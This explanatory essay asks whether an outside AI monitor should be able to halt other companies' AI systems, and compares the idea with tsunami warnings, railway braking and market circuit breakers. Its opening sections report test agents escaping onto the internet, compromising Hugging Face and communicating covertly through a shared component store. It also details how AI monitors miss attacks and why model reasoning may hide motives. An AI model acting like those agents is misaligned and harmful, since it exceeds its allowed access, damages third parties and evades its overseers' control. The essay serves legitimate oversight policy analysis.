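# Giving an outside AI monitor the power to stop other people's systems

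## What it means for an outside monitor to compel a stop

An outside monitor is a system that watches the activity of several companies or public bodies and belongs to none of them. Most monitors only give warnings. A tsunami warning centre tells coastal authorities that a wave may be coming, and the authorities decide whether to clear the beach. Stock markets are stricter. A fall of a set size halts trading, and no broker may opt out. A more recent idea is to have an AI system watch other companies' AI systems, which must stop when it raises an alarm. No law or working scheme gives an AI system that power over other companies. The parts of such an arrangement exist separately, in railway rule books, safety law and the switches that AI companies have built for themselves, so any case for or against it has to be reasoned from those.

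An incident in July 2026 helps explain the interest. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, when about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as browsers and code) got out onto the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *The Law of Stop* by the law professor Oren Perez (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own machines, but it could not halt the agents at their source. More generally, the campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system can only look for the right people there and try to persuade them, which may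 take days.

### The terms

The operator is the company or body that runs the monitored system. A trigger is the condition that sets off an intervention, which may be a slowdown, a restriction or a complete halt. An intervention is binding if the operator may not lawfully refuse it or cannot physically prevent it. An operator can still defy a legal order and pay the fine, but it cannot run a system on chips that have stopped working.

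A stop can go wrong in two ways. A false stop is an intervention when no danger justified it, and a missed stop is a failure to intervene when a danger did. Perez illustrates both with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The button worked, but nobody had pressed it. A needless press can also injure people, because an emergency stop takes effect at once and may throw riders off their feet.

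### Ten companies and one alarm

Suppose one outside monitor, itself an AI model, oversees ten AI companies. Every hour, it reviews the activity logs of each company's systems and may raise an alarm about any company. At most, it can stop a flagged company's model from producing output for one hour, while the other nine companies' models keep running.

At 3 a.m., the monitor raises an alarm about one of the ten. Agents there have spent the past hour collecting passwords for machines unrelated to their assigned task. This might be the start of a break-in, or it might be a security exercise that the company itself ordered, which is how the July incident began. What happens next depends on how much power the monitor has.

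If the monitor can only report, it enters the finding in a record that a regulator or the public reads later, perhaps after weeks. The company alone decides whether to keep running its agents and is responsible for what they do. A mistaken entry doesn't stop the agents, but it may damage the company's reputation, and the monitor's owner then owes the company a correction.

A warning leaves the decision to the person who receives it. When the company's duty engineer gets a call about a possible break-in, she has to choose whether to pause the model. If she pauses it for nothing, the company bears the consequences of its own choice. If she lets it run and the break-in is real, the company can't claim it didn't know. A warning can fail because the recipient misjudges it. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed control room alarms to a familiar problem with condensate.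 Gas had set off the alarms, and it killed four workers.

Under an order, the company no longer decides whether to stop, but it still carries out the stop. The engineer must now pause the model, but because a person still does it, somebody who knows about the exercise has a last chance to object, or to disobey and take the consequences. Railways used orders like this for decades. Crews clipped small explosive charges to the rail behind a stalled train, and the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required a driver who ran over one to stop. The body that runs the monitor is now mainly to blame for a false stop, since the company only obeyed. A company that ignores a justified order is responsible for the consequences.

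With direct actuation, the monitor's signal cuts off the model's output without anyone at the company deciding to stop it, and the engineer finds out when the output ends. Nobody can fault the company for how it responded to the signal, because it had no choice to make. Responsibility for a false stop must fall on the people who earlier built the monitor, set its threshold and gave it the power to stop the system. After a missed stop, the company also has a new excuse, that the monitor had recently passed its systems.

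No court has had to divide the blame for an AI monitor's order, so this allocation is an inference from the ordinary idea that responsibility follows the power to decide. In practice, blame often falls on someone else. Perez uses the term "liability sponge" for the person at the controls who absorbs the blame without having had control. The duty engineer could easily become one, especially under arrangements that fall between a warning and an order, such as OpenAI's. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor alerts OpenAI's staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. People still decide, but the default is to stop, and a tired responder may struggle to identify a false alarm in that time. OpenAI's declared goal is fully autonomous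 shutdown for severe issues, which would remove the 30-minute review.

Engineers have long had terms for these levels of control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A monitor that reports or warns gathers and analyses information. One that can order a stop also chooses the action, and one that can stop the system directly also carries it out. A finer scale, which the engineering encyclopedia PetroWiki reproduces, distinguishes between a computer that acts if a person approves, one that acts unless a person disapproves, and one that acts and then informs the person. OpenAI's procedure is close to acting unless a person disapproves, though staff rather than software carry out the action.

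A monitor need not have the same power over every kind of alarm. Perez notes that on current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the alarm only sends a message, and the driver decides whether to stop there or go on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. The alarm works differently between stations because stopping there might itself do more harm. An AI system in the middle of running a hospital's records or a power grid is more like a train between stations.

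### Off-switches, auditors and regulators

The closest working example of direct actuation in AI is an operator's own off-switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of models in training and, depending on the risk, either raise an alert or pause the job directly by sending its identifier to Control Room. The next time that job requests output, the software checks its permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are cached and take that long to clear. If Control Room fails, or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back.

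An outside monitor could use the same machinery as Control Room. The difference is that OpenAI can retune Control Room, overrule it or decide that a given risk is worth running, and a company has reasons to do so. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Peter Hall interviews Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, who thinks the incentives are against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would disrupt a company's operations and hurt its competitive position. An outside monitor takes the decision away from the company that would suffer this harm. The drawback is that the company also knows the most about the system.

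An auditor is also independent, but arrives after the event and can only report. The EU's scientific panel on AI, a body of independent experts, can issue a formal alert about a general-purpose model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk, but it cannot make anyone act on the alert. A regulator can compel action, but it works through officials, often slowly, and usually on evidence from the regulated firm. Perez sets out how uneven these powers are. In the United States, a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on its kind, whereas the monitor in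 the example checks every hour.

### What an AI adds to a sensor

The monitor doesn't have to be an AI. The trigger can be a simple rule attached to a sensor. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Because the condition is simple, an operator knows in advance what will trigger a stop, and an outsider can check afterwards whether the condition was met.

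Such a rule covers only the danger its author foresaw. Before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, they had found a way to communicate with one another through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. A rule about internet access does not cover that. A simple rule also misses an agent that goes astray in small steps, each reasonable on its own. A monitor that has learned what trouble looks like can recognize the pattern across those steps. In an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez reports, a fairly simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. According to Axios, OpenAI says the monitoring it has since put in place would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

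The same learning makes the verdicts hard to predict. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, Anthropic described running its monitoring ten times on the same 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 attacks in every run, missed 20 in every run, and caught the other 12 only in some runs. This inconsistency is tolerable when the monitor only issues warnings, because a person reviews them. If its orders were binding, two companies could do the same thing on the same night and only one would have to stop.

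Updating a monitor can also change which conduct it stops. OpenAI used a new version of its safeguards to replay a small set of cases in which a model had pursued actions the company did not want. The new version caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. Under a binding monitor, however, such an improvement means that an operator who has changed nothing may be halted for conduct the previous version allowed. Inspecting the monitor's grounds for a halt does not settle whether it was justified, because many monitors rely on the watched model's written reasoning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged that such reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

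### Five questions for any stop

Perez argues that a stop is more an institution than a device, and that anyone who sets one up has to answer four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence suffices, and whose knowledge counts. He developed the questions from legal writing on human oversight of AI, applied them to escalators, chemical plants and railways, and tried them on a record of AI incidents. The answers are longer for the ten companies than for an escalator, where anyone present may stop the staircase, a hazard in plain sight is enough evidence, and everybody's knowledge counts.

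A pause stops less than the word suggests. Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips underneath, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. The pause in the example acts only on the model, so instructions the agents have already sent may still go through, and the pause cannot take back any passwords they have passed on.

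Who may stop a system is a legal question, but the system also needs proof that a stop command comes from someone with that authority. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A monitor that can stop systems at ten companies needs a signal that nobody can forge, because anyone who forged it could stop the systems at all ten.

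Existing law mostly leaves it to the regulated party to judge the evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system must suspend it on having "reason to consider" that it presents a risk, and the business decides whether it has such a reason. With an outside monitor, that decision no longer rests with the business. Somebody still has to settle how much evidence justifies a stop, such as whether an hour of collecting passwords is enough or the monitor must also see one used.

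The right response to the three o'clock alarm depends on whose knowledge counts. The company may know that the exercise was authorised. If it can cancel the pause by saying so, it regains its veto, but if the monitor disregards what the company says, it will halt legitimate security work. The monitor's own knowledge is only as independent as its sources. If it relies on logs supplied by the company, it sees only what the company chose to record.

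A fifth question is the restart rule, the condition under which a stopped system may run again. Perez discusses resumption at length but does not treat it as a separate question, and finds no AI law that settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Aviation provides one answer. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, it set no date for the fleet's return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections required on every aircraft before it could fly again.

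The pause in the example follows a much cruder rule and ends after an hour. At four o'clock the model starts up, the agents go back to their exercise, and at the next check they are collecting passwords again. A pause that keeps renewing like this can last for days, even though nobody decided on more than an hour. If proof of repair were required instead, as in aviation, someone would have to judge the proof. If the monitor does, the company has to satisfy the same system whose verdict it disputes.

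## Tsunami warnings: detection kept apart from command

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu has watched for tsunamis on behalf of the countries around the Pacific since 1965. The United States runs it, so it is an outside monitor for every other country, and it cannot order evacuations in any of them.

A tsunami usually starts when an undersea earthquake lifts or drops part of the seabed and the water above it. Vibrations from the earthquake travel more than ten times as fast as the waves (Bernard and Titov, *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products*, 2015). The warning centre can therefore detect the earthquake before the waves arrive, but this is only indirect evidence of a tsunami. The magnitude of an earthquake is a poor guide to the size of the tsunami, and nobody can measure the waves until they pass a gauge.

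### From the first tremor to the all-clear

The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014) gives a timeline of a typical event. About two minutes after a large earthquake, the vibrations reach the nearest of some 500 seismic stations and set off alarms at the centre. By the eighth minute, analysts have a first estimate of the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude. By the tenth, they send a message. If the earthquake was shallow and under the sea, the message's content follows almost mechanically from the magnitude.

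| Estimated magnitude | First message |
|---|---|
| 6.5 to 7.0 | No tsunami threat, though small changes in sea level are possible |
| 7.1 to 7.5 | Possible threat to coasts within 300 km |
| 7.6 to 7.8 | Possible threat to coasts within 1,000 km |
| 7.9 or more | Possible threat to coasts that a tsunami could reach within three hours |

Staff may depart from these rules based on their scientific judgment. The first message gives no wave heights, because the analysts know too little to forecast them. An error of only 0.2 in the earthquake's magnitude changes the forecast height by a factor of two.

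At about 25 minutes, a slower analysis of the seismic data shows how the fault moved. A fault whose sides slide past each other horizontally displaces much less water than one that pushes the seabed up. The analysts feed the result into a computer model of the ocean, and at about 40 minutes they send a second message with expected wave heights for each stretch of coast.

Meanwhile, they watch more than 600 sea-level stations. Most are on the coast, where the shape of a bay or harbour distorts the waves. Deep-ocean sensors give cleaner readings, which analysts use to correct the model, and the forecast may go up or down as a result. The centre ends its messages once the gauges show that no dangerous tsunami formed or that the waves have died down. Even in its last message, the centre doesn't declare any particular beach safe. Local officials decide when people may go back.

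### Who may order an evacuation

The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, a UNESCO body, coordinates four regional warning systems. Its *Tsunami Watch Operations* (2025) describes the international centres as "advice-only". Each country designates a national centre with the authority to issue official alerts to its population. The national centre may rely on the international forecast, its own analysis or both. It then informs the disaster management offices, which act on the alert.

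Until October 2014, the Honolulu centre also assigned each country a level of alert, either a "watch" or a "warning". This caused confusion when a country's own experts chose a different level. The centre therefore dropped both words from its international messages and now reports only the expected threat. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission justified the change on the principle that each country is sovereign and responsible for the safety of its own people.

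Leaving the decision with the country also makes practical sense, because a forecast of one-metre waves isn't enough to decide how to respond. The danger depends on whether the waves arrive at high or low tide, and on who is near the water. A national authority may evacuate one part of a coast and only close the beaches and harbours on another. To avoid competing with such instructions, the international centre keeps its public recommendations general and sends its detailed maps only to designated government offices.

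In the United States, states, counties and cities make the decision instead of the national government. On December 5, 2024, an earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California at 10:44 in the morning. At 10:49, the National Tsunami Warning Center in Palmer, Alaska, issued *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2024). It put the coast from Davenport, near Santa Cruz, to southern Oregon, including San Francisco Bay, under a warning.

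Some cities and counties then ordered evacuations, while others only passed on the warning by text message and social media, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Northern California's rare tsunami warning* (2024). Berkeley evacuated its marina and waterfront, its city manager Buddenhagen reported in *2024 Tsunami Warning* (2025). At 11:24, the National Tsunami Warning Center revised the earthquake's magnitude but kept the warning in force (*Public Tsunami Message Number 2*, 2024). It cancelled the warning at 11:54 but told people to stay out of the hazard zones until local officials said it was safe to return (*Public Tsunami Message Number 3*, 2024).

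The federal centre's formal role was only to warn, but its warning also triggered public alerts automatically. Of the three levels of American tsunami alert (watch, advisory and warning), only a warning triggers mobile phone alerts, emergency broadcasts and sirens, according to the Washington State Tsunami Program's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026). An official told the Lost Coast Outpost that the phone alerts go to whole counties without prior notice to the county. In Berkeley, phones displayed the words "You are in danger," the seismology student Savvas Marcou recalled in *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* (2025). Someone on a beach would find it hard to tell this from an order. Local officials still had the legal authority to order an evacuation, but they had lost the chance to decide before the public reacted.

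A dispute over the word "advisory" shows why such a connection matters. Forecasters issue a tsunami advisory when they expect waves of one to three feet, and a warning when they expect at least three feet and flooding on land. The National Weather Service decided to remove advisories from all its alerts because many people misunderstood the term in weather forecasts. Coastal states and territories objected. The Washington State Tsunami Program argues that without the middle level, waves of little more than a foot would set off phones and sirens and cause unnecessary mass evacuations. One proposed replacement was a second kind of warning for beaches and boats, but the automatic systems might not be able to tell the two warnings apart.

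An AI monitor could gain power in the same way. If companies connected their own shutdown software to its alarms, which were officially only advice, a change in how the monitor labelled its findings would change which systems stopped.

### False alarms and a fatal underestimate

The older Pacific system, which relied on earthquake data and coastal gauges, had a false-alarm rate of 75%. Bernard and Titov count an alarm as false when people evacuated and the tsunami then did not flood the land, so only one evacuation in four came before a flood. The 75% figure describes warnings before deep-ocean sensors came into use and is not an estimate of the present rate.

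One of those false alarms, in May 1986, changed the system. The warning led Hawaii to evacuate Waikiki and send all state employees home. Traffic jammed, and cars were stuck inside the evacuation zones. The tsunami arrived on time but flooded nothing. The state put the cost at about $41 million. Businesses and the public blamed the warning centre, even though it could only recommend an evacuation and the state made the decision.

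The following year, the centre's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), began a research programme to forecast flooding from measurements in the deep ocean. The programme led to a network of buoys that transmit readings of a tsunami while it is far from shore. In November 2003, data from two of them indicated that a tsunami from the Aleutian Islands would be only 0.3 metres high in Hawaii, which helped the state avoid an unnecessary evacuation. In March 2011, data from four buoys near Japan produced a flood forecast for Hawaii six hours before the waves arrived, and this time an evacuation was justified.

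Deep-ocean readings come too late when the earthquake is close to shore. After the 2024 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, the first waves could have reached the coast in less than half an hour, before any crossed the deep-ocean sensors, the geologist Lori Dengler wrote in *Ready for the Big One?* (2024). The national centre must issue an alert within five minutes, but learning how the fault moved may take twenty, according to Owen's *Anatomy of a tsunami warning* (2025). In this case the fault had slipped horizontally, which seldom produces a tsunami. No gauge recorded a wave higher than 10 centimetres, according to NOAA's *Cape Mendocino, California Tsunami, December 5, 2024*.

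By then the warning had gone to about 5 million phones, some of them far inland in places such as Redding (Humboldt County Civil Grand Jury, *The Next Wave in Tsunami Warnings in Humboldt*, 2026). The warning covered such a large area partly because the alert system divides the west coast at only seven points and cannot warn part of a section. People in Humboldt County blocked the roads as they drove toward high ground. Dengler points out that ambulances would have struggled to get through if the earthquake had injured anyone. The phone system did not send the cancellation, so local agencies had to announce it themselves.

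The warning also depended partly on chance, because measurement error near the threshold can determine whether millions of people receive an alert. The centre first estimated the magnitude at 7.3 and later lowered it to 7.0. Dengler told the North Coast Journal that the centre would have issued no warning at 6.9. The international accuracy target is 0.3 of a magnitude unit, so even a centre that meets it cannot reliably tell a 6.9 from a 7.0 in the first minutes. A monitor that could order stops would have the same problem at any threshold. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

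Japan's experience in March 2011 shows the harm that an error in the other direction, an underestimate, can do. The earthquake struck at 14:46, and the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning three minutes later. It estimated the magnitude at 7.9 and forecast waves of six metres in Miyagi Prefecture and three in Iwate and Fukushima. The true magnitude was 9.0, so the earthquake released roughly 45 times as much energy as estimated. The waves at several coastal gauges exceeded eight metres before the readings broke off. About 20,000 people died or went missing.

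The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) traces the error to the agency's fast method of estimating magnitude. The method measures short seismic waves, which look much the same in a huge earthquake as in a large one. A slower method that uses longer waves should have corrected the estimate after 15 minutes, but the shaking was so strong that most of the instruments went off their scale. The estimate also seemed plausible because research had led the agency to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in the region.

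At about 15:10, a buoy ten kilometres offshore recorded a rapid rise in sea level, and the agency responded four minutes later by raising its forecast for Miyagi to more than ten metres. At 15:30, it forecast waves of more than ten metres along the coast from Iwate to near Tokyo. Many people never received these updates. Some may have stayed where they were because they thought a three-metre wave would not top the sea wall. Others may have been reassured by early bulletins that accurately reported a first wave of 0.2 metres.

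If the first estimate of a very large earthquake's magnitude looks unreliable, the agency now assumes the largest magnitude expected in that area. Its first warning then describes the coming waves as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height that people might take too literally. This will cause more false alarms after large earthquakes, which the agency accepts because a power failure may prevent the second, better warning from arriving.

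The magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025, off the far east of Russia, is harder to classify. It led to evacuations in Hawaii, where waves reached five feet in Hilo and Kahului, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense. The United States issues a warning at three feet. In a newspaper column that month, Wiens (2025) argued that such alerts are not false alarms. But by Bernard and Titov's stricter definition, the warning was false wherever people evacuated and the land stayed dry. Anyone counting an AI monitor's false stops would first have to decide, for example, whether a stop was false if the danger was real but smaller than the monitor predicted.

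### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

A false alarm does further damage if it makes people less likely to act on the next warning, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The Washington State Tsunami Program fears that more frequent tsunami warnings would have this effect, but presents no measurements. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of the idea that people tire of following safety advice, describes many reports of people who died in wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides because they had stopped evacuating after several false alarms. Some of them may still have trusted the warnings but found evacuating too exhausting to do again.

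Studies that measure the effect disagree. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. In 1996, officials on the South Carolina coast called for evacuations before Hurricane Bertha and, two months later, before Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in a 1998 study that the false alarm over Bertha played little part in people's decisions about Fran.

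Both results could be right. The tornado study compares casualties across areas, so it can't show what any one person believed about a warning. The hurricane study uses people's answers about their own decisions, but they had lived through only one recent false alarm, and people may forgive a single mistake more easily than a long series.

People may also keep trusting warnings after false alarms if they are told that the warnings are uncertain. A 2026 paper on volcanoes, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, reports that compliance suffers most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. The paper also observes that missed eruptions have done more lasting harm to reputations than false alarms. In 1976, authorities evacuated people around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, and later assessments judged the decision justified even though the expected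 eruption did not follow. The failure to warn people before the eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia still attracts criticism.

All of this concerns people who were free to ignore the warning. A company could not lawfully ignore a binding stop, so if it lost trust in the monitor, it might instead challenge the stops in court or lobby for a higher threshold.

### Why trains may brake without asking

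During the 2024 warning, BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail operator, stopped running trains through the tunnel under the bay, according to NOAA. The tsunami centre could not stop the trains itself. Some railways do, however, let an earthquake signal apply the brakes automatically.

This is possible because an earthquake sends out fast, weak vibrations ahead of the slower, more destructive ones. A sensor near the source can detect the early vibrations and send a warning that arrives before the slower ones. Marcou recalled that in 2024, people in Berkeley got phone alerts to take cover about a minute and a half before they felt light shaking. People closer to an earthquake get only a few seconds of warning, or none.

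Japan's high-speed railways place seismometers along the coast and beside the tracks. When a sensor detects a dangerous earthquake, the system cuts the electricity to the line, which makes the trains brake automatically. No driver or controller has to approve. In March 2011, the system began to brake trains in the north-east before the strongest shaking reached them, and no bullet train with passengers aboard derailed. The system helps less when the earthquake is directly below. In October 2004, a train travelling at about 200 km/h in Niigata Prefecture derailed because the shaking arrived almost at once, though nobody on board died.

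Direct actuation is easier to accept here than in a tsunami evacuation, mainly because there is no time for anything else. A controller who took twenty seconds to consider the alarm might use up all the warning time. A tsunami usually allows minutes or hours, enough for an official to look at a forecast and decide.

The railway's operators also know in advance that the train should stop in an earthquake. Trains stop routinely, and the passengers can stay in their seats. Stopping between stations carries risks, but running at full speed on shaking rails is more dangerous. An evacuation, by contrast, involves moving thousands of people who may never have practised it, and some may get hurt on the way.

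If the alarm was false, staff check the line and the trains restart, usually after a short delay. Hawaii could not undo its 1986 evacuation so easily. The trigger is also more reliable, because the sensor has already detected the earthquake that threatens the train, whereas a tsunami centre has to infer a wave from an earthquake that may not have caused one.

Some AI systems are like the train in these respects. An agent writing software can usually stop for ten minutes without harm and then carry on, unlike an agent running a hospital's records.

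The Japanese railways, however, are not subject to an outside monitor. East Japan Railway Company runs the bullet trains in the north-east and owns both the trains and the seismometers along its lines. It sets the threshold for stopping a train and bears the consequences of both needless stops and derailments. In this respect its system is closer to OpenAI's Control Room. Since 2017, the company has also used data from a national research institute's seabed sensors, but the institute only supplies measurements, and the company decides which ones should stop a train.

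BART comes closer to giving an outside monitor the power to stop its trains. When an earthquake alert from the US Geological Survey, a federal agency, predicts strong enough shaking, BART's software slows the trains without waiting for staff approval. But BART chose to connect its trains to the alerts, and it can disconnect them.

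## Stock market circuit breakers: a published rule that binds everyone

When share prices fall far enough in one day, every stock exchange in the United States stops trading. Stockbrokers cannot opt out of the halt, unlike BART, which can disconnect its trains from the earthquake alerts. Traders call this rule a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts off an overloaded electrical circuit. It interrupts falls so steep that sellers may not find buyers.

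### From a 7% fall to a reopening auction

The rule tracks the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. The length of a halt depends on how far the index has fallen since the previous day's close and on the time of day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | From 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
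| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so after a 7% halt, trading stops again only if the index is down 13%. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a group of exchanges and advisers from trading firms counted only 16 falls since 1962 that reached 7% at any point in the day. On November 5, 2026, the index closed down 4.36%, its steepest daily fall since April 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026), but this was still well short of the first threshold.

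The halt needs almost no human decision. Each morning, a central processor that collects prices from the exchanges calculates the day's three thresholds. From 9:30 it receives a new index value every second, and when the index has fallen 7%, it sends a message to the whole market. Each exchange then issues a halt for the shares it lists.

Traders can generally enter and cancel orders during the halt, but nobody trades. After the 15 minutes, the listing exchange holds an auction, in which it compares the waiting orders and looks for a single price at which buyers and sellers can trade. Other exchanges effectively have to wait for this auction before they resume trading the share.

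### Price bands for single stocks

The market-wide rule does not apply when one company's shares collapse on an otherwise calm day. A second rule, limit up/limit down, covers that case by setting a price band for each share. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that the processors set limits above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limits are 5% from that average for most large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $25.00, nobody may trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25.

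If the price falls until the lowest offer to sell is $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel that offer. If it remains, trading in the share pauses for at least five minutes on every exchange. This delay means that a single mistaken order need not stop trading if somebody cancels it quickly. Prices reached a limit 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 pauses followed, or about 43 on an average trading day. Most pauses involved smaller companies.

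### Who writes the rules and who must obey

The exchanges draft both rules together with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's own regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees stock markets, must approve the rules. A committee administers the price bands, with one member from each exchange and one from the industry regulator. The market-wide halt depends on an index calculated by S&P Dow Jones Indices, a private company that the SEC does not supervise the way it supervises exchanges.

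A broker cannot avoid circuit breakers by trading elsewhere. Many brokers run their own trading venues, but these must also enforce the price bands (SEC, 2015). A market-wide halt closes every exchange, and the law firm Sidley notes in *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) that the halt also prohibits trades brokers arrange privately.

For a single broker, a circuit breaker is close to an outside monitor that can halt the broker's trading directly. But the exchanges as a group wrote the rule that stops them, and they can ask the SEC to change it.

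### How the thresholds changed

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that disorder and failing systems had in effect halted trading, and that it would be better to plan halts in advance. The exchanges' first rule, in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (then about 12%) and for two hours if it fell 400 (then about 19%).

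Share prices then rose so much that a drop of a fixed number of points became a much smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points in January 1997, but by October this was a fall of only 4.54%. The Dow fell that far by 2:36 p.m. on October 27, and trading stopped for half an hour. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and a second halt at 3:30 p.m. closed the market for the day.

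The rule worked as written but in effect produced a false stop. SEC staff later judged that the thresholds were far too low. The Dow had fallen as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that sellers couldn't find buyers. The prospect of an early close may even have encouraged people to sell after the first halt.

In April 1998, the exchanges switched the thresholds from points to percentages and set the first at 10%. This proved too high in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. The market-wide breaker was not triggered, and even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

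The current rule dates from 2012, when the exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7%, extended the hours during which it applies and replaced the Dow with the much broader S&P 500. They had already introduced breakers for single stocks, and in 2013 they began replacing these with price bands, which SEC economists describe as more finely calibrated. By then the first market-wide threshold had moved from 12% to about 5%, then to 10% and then to 7%. The MWCB Working Group concedes that nobody can set this threshold with great precision.

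### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% threshold first stopped the market at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it did so four times in eight trading days.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the day's low | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

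On March 16, the halt came one second after the opening, before most stocks in the index had started trading on the exchanges that list them. Prices fell further after all four halts.

The halts mostly worked. Trading in all of the more than 9,000 listed shares and funds stopped in time. About 5,000 trades in options (rights to buy or sell shares at a set price) went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. The Chicago futures exchange CME did not receive the processor's messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, by which time about 4,400 contracts had been traded.

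The SEC asked the exchanges to review the halts. The resulting MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that prices fluctuated less after the reopening auctions. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, usually the most volatile part of the day, so some of the drop in volatility might have happened without them. The group was also assessing its own members' rule, with advice from large trading firms.

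The academic study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared prices before and after the halts and found a more mixed result. Volatility and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume recovered and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, also found them effective. The evidence supports keeping the breaker, but gives weaker support to the claim that it calms people straight away.

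Some reviewers at first questioned stopping the market so soon after the opening. They dropped the objection as the halts went on, partly because traders had come to know the rule and an exception would have complicated it. The group also rejected a return to a 10% threshold, which an advisory panel had favoured in 2016 after reports that selling in China intensified near a 7% threshold.

### Many small halts on August 24, 2015

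On the morning of August 24, 2015, American share prices fell sharply after a sell-off in Asia. The market-wide breaker did not trigger, although by some measures the market had fallen more than 7%. An SEC research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, attributes this to the late opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Five minutes into the session, only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there had started trading. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the others, so it showed a fall of no more than 5.2%. The largest fund that tracks the index was down as much as 7.8%.

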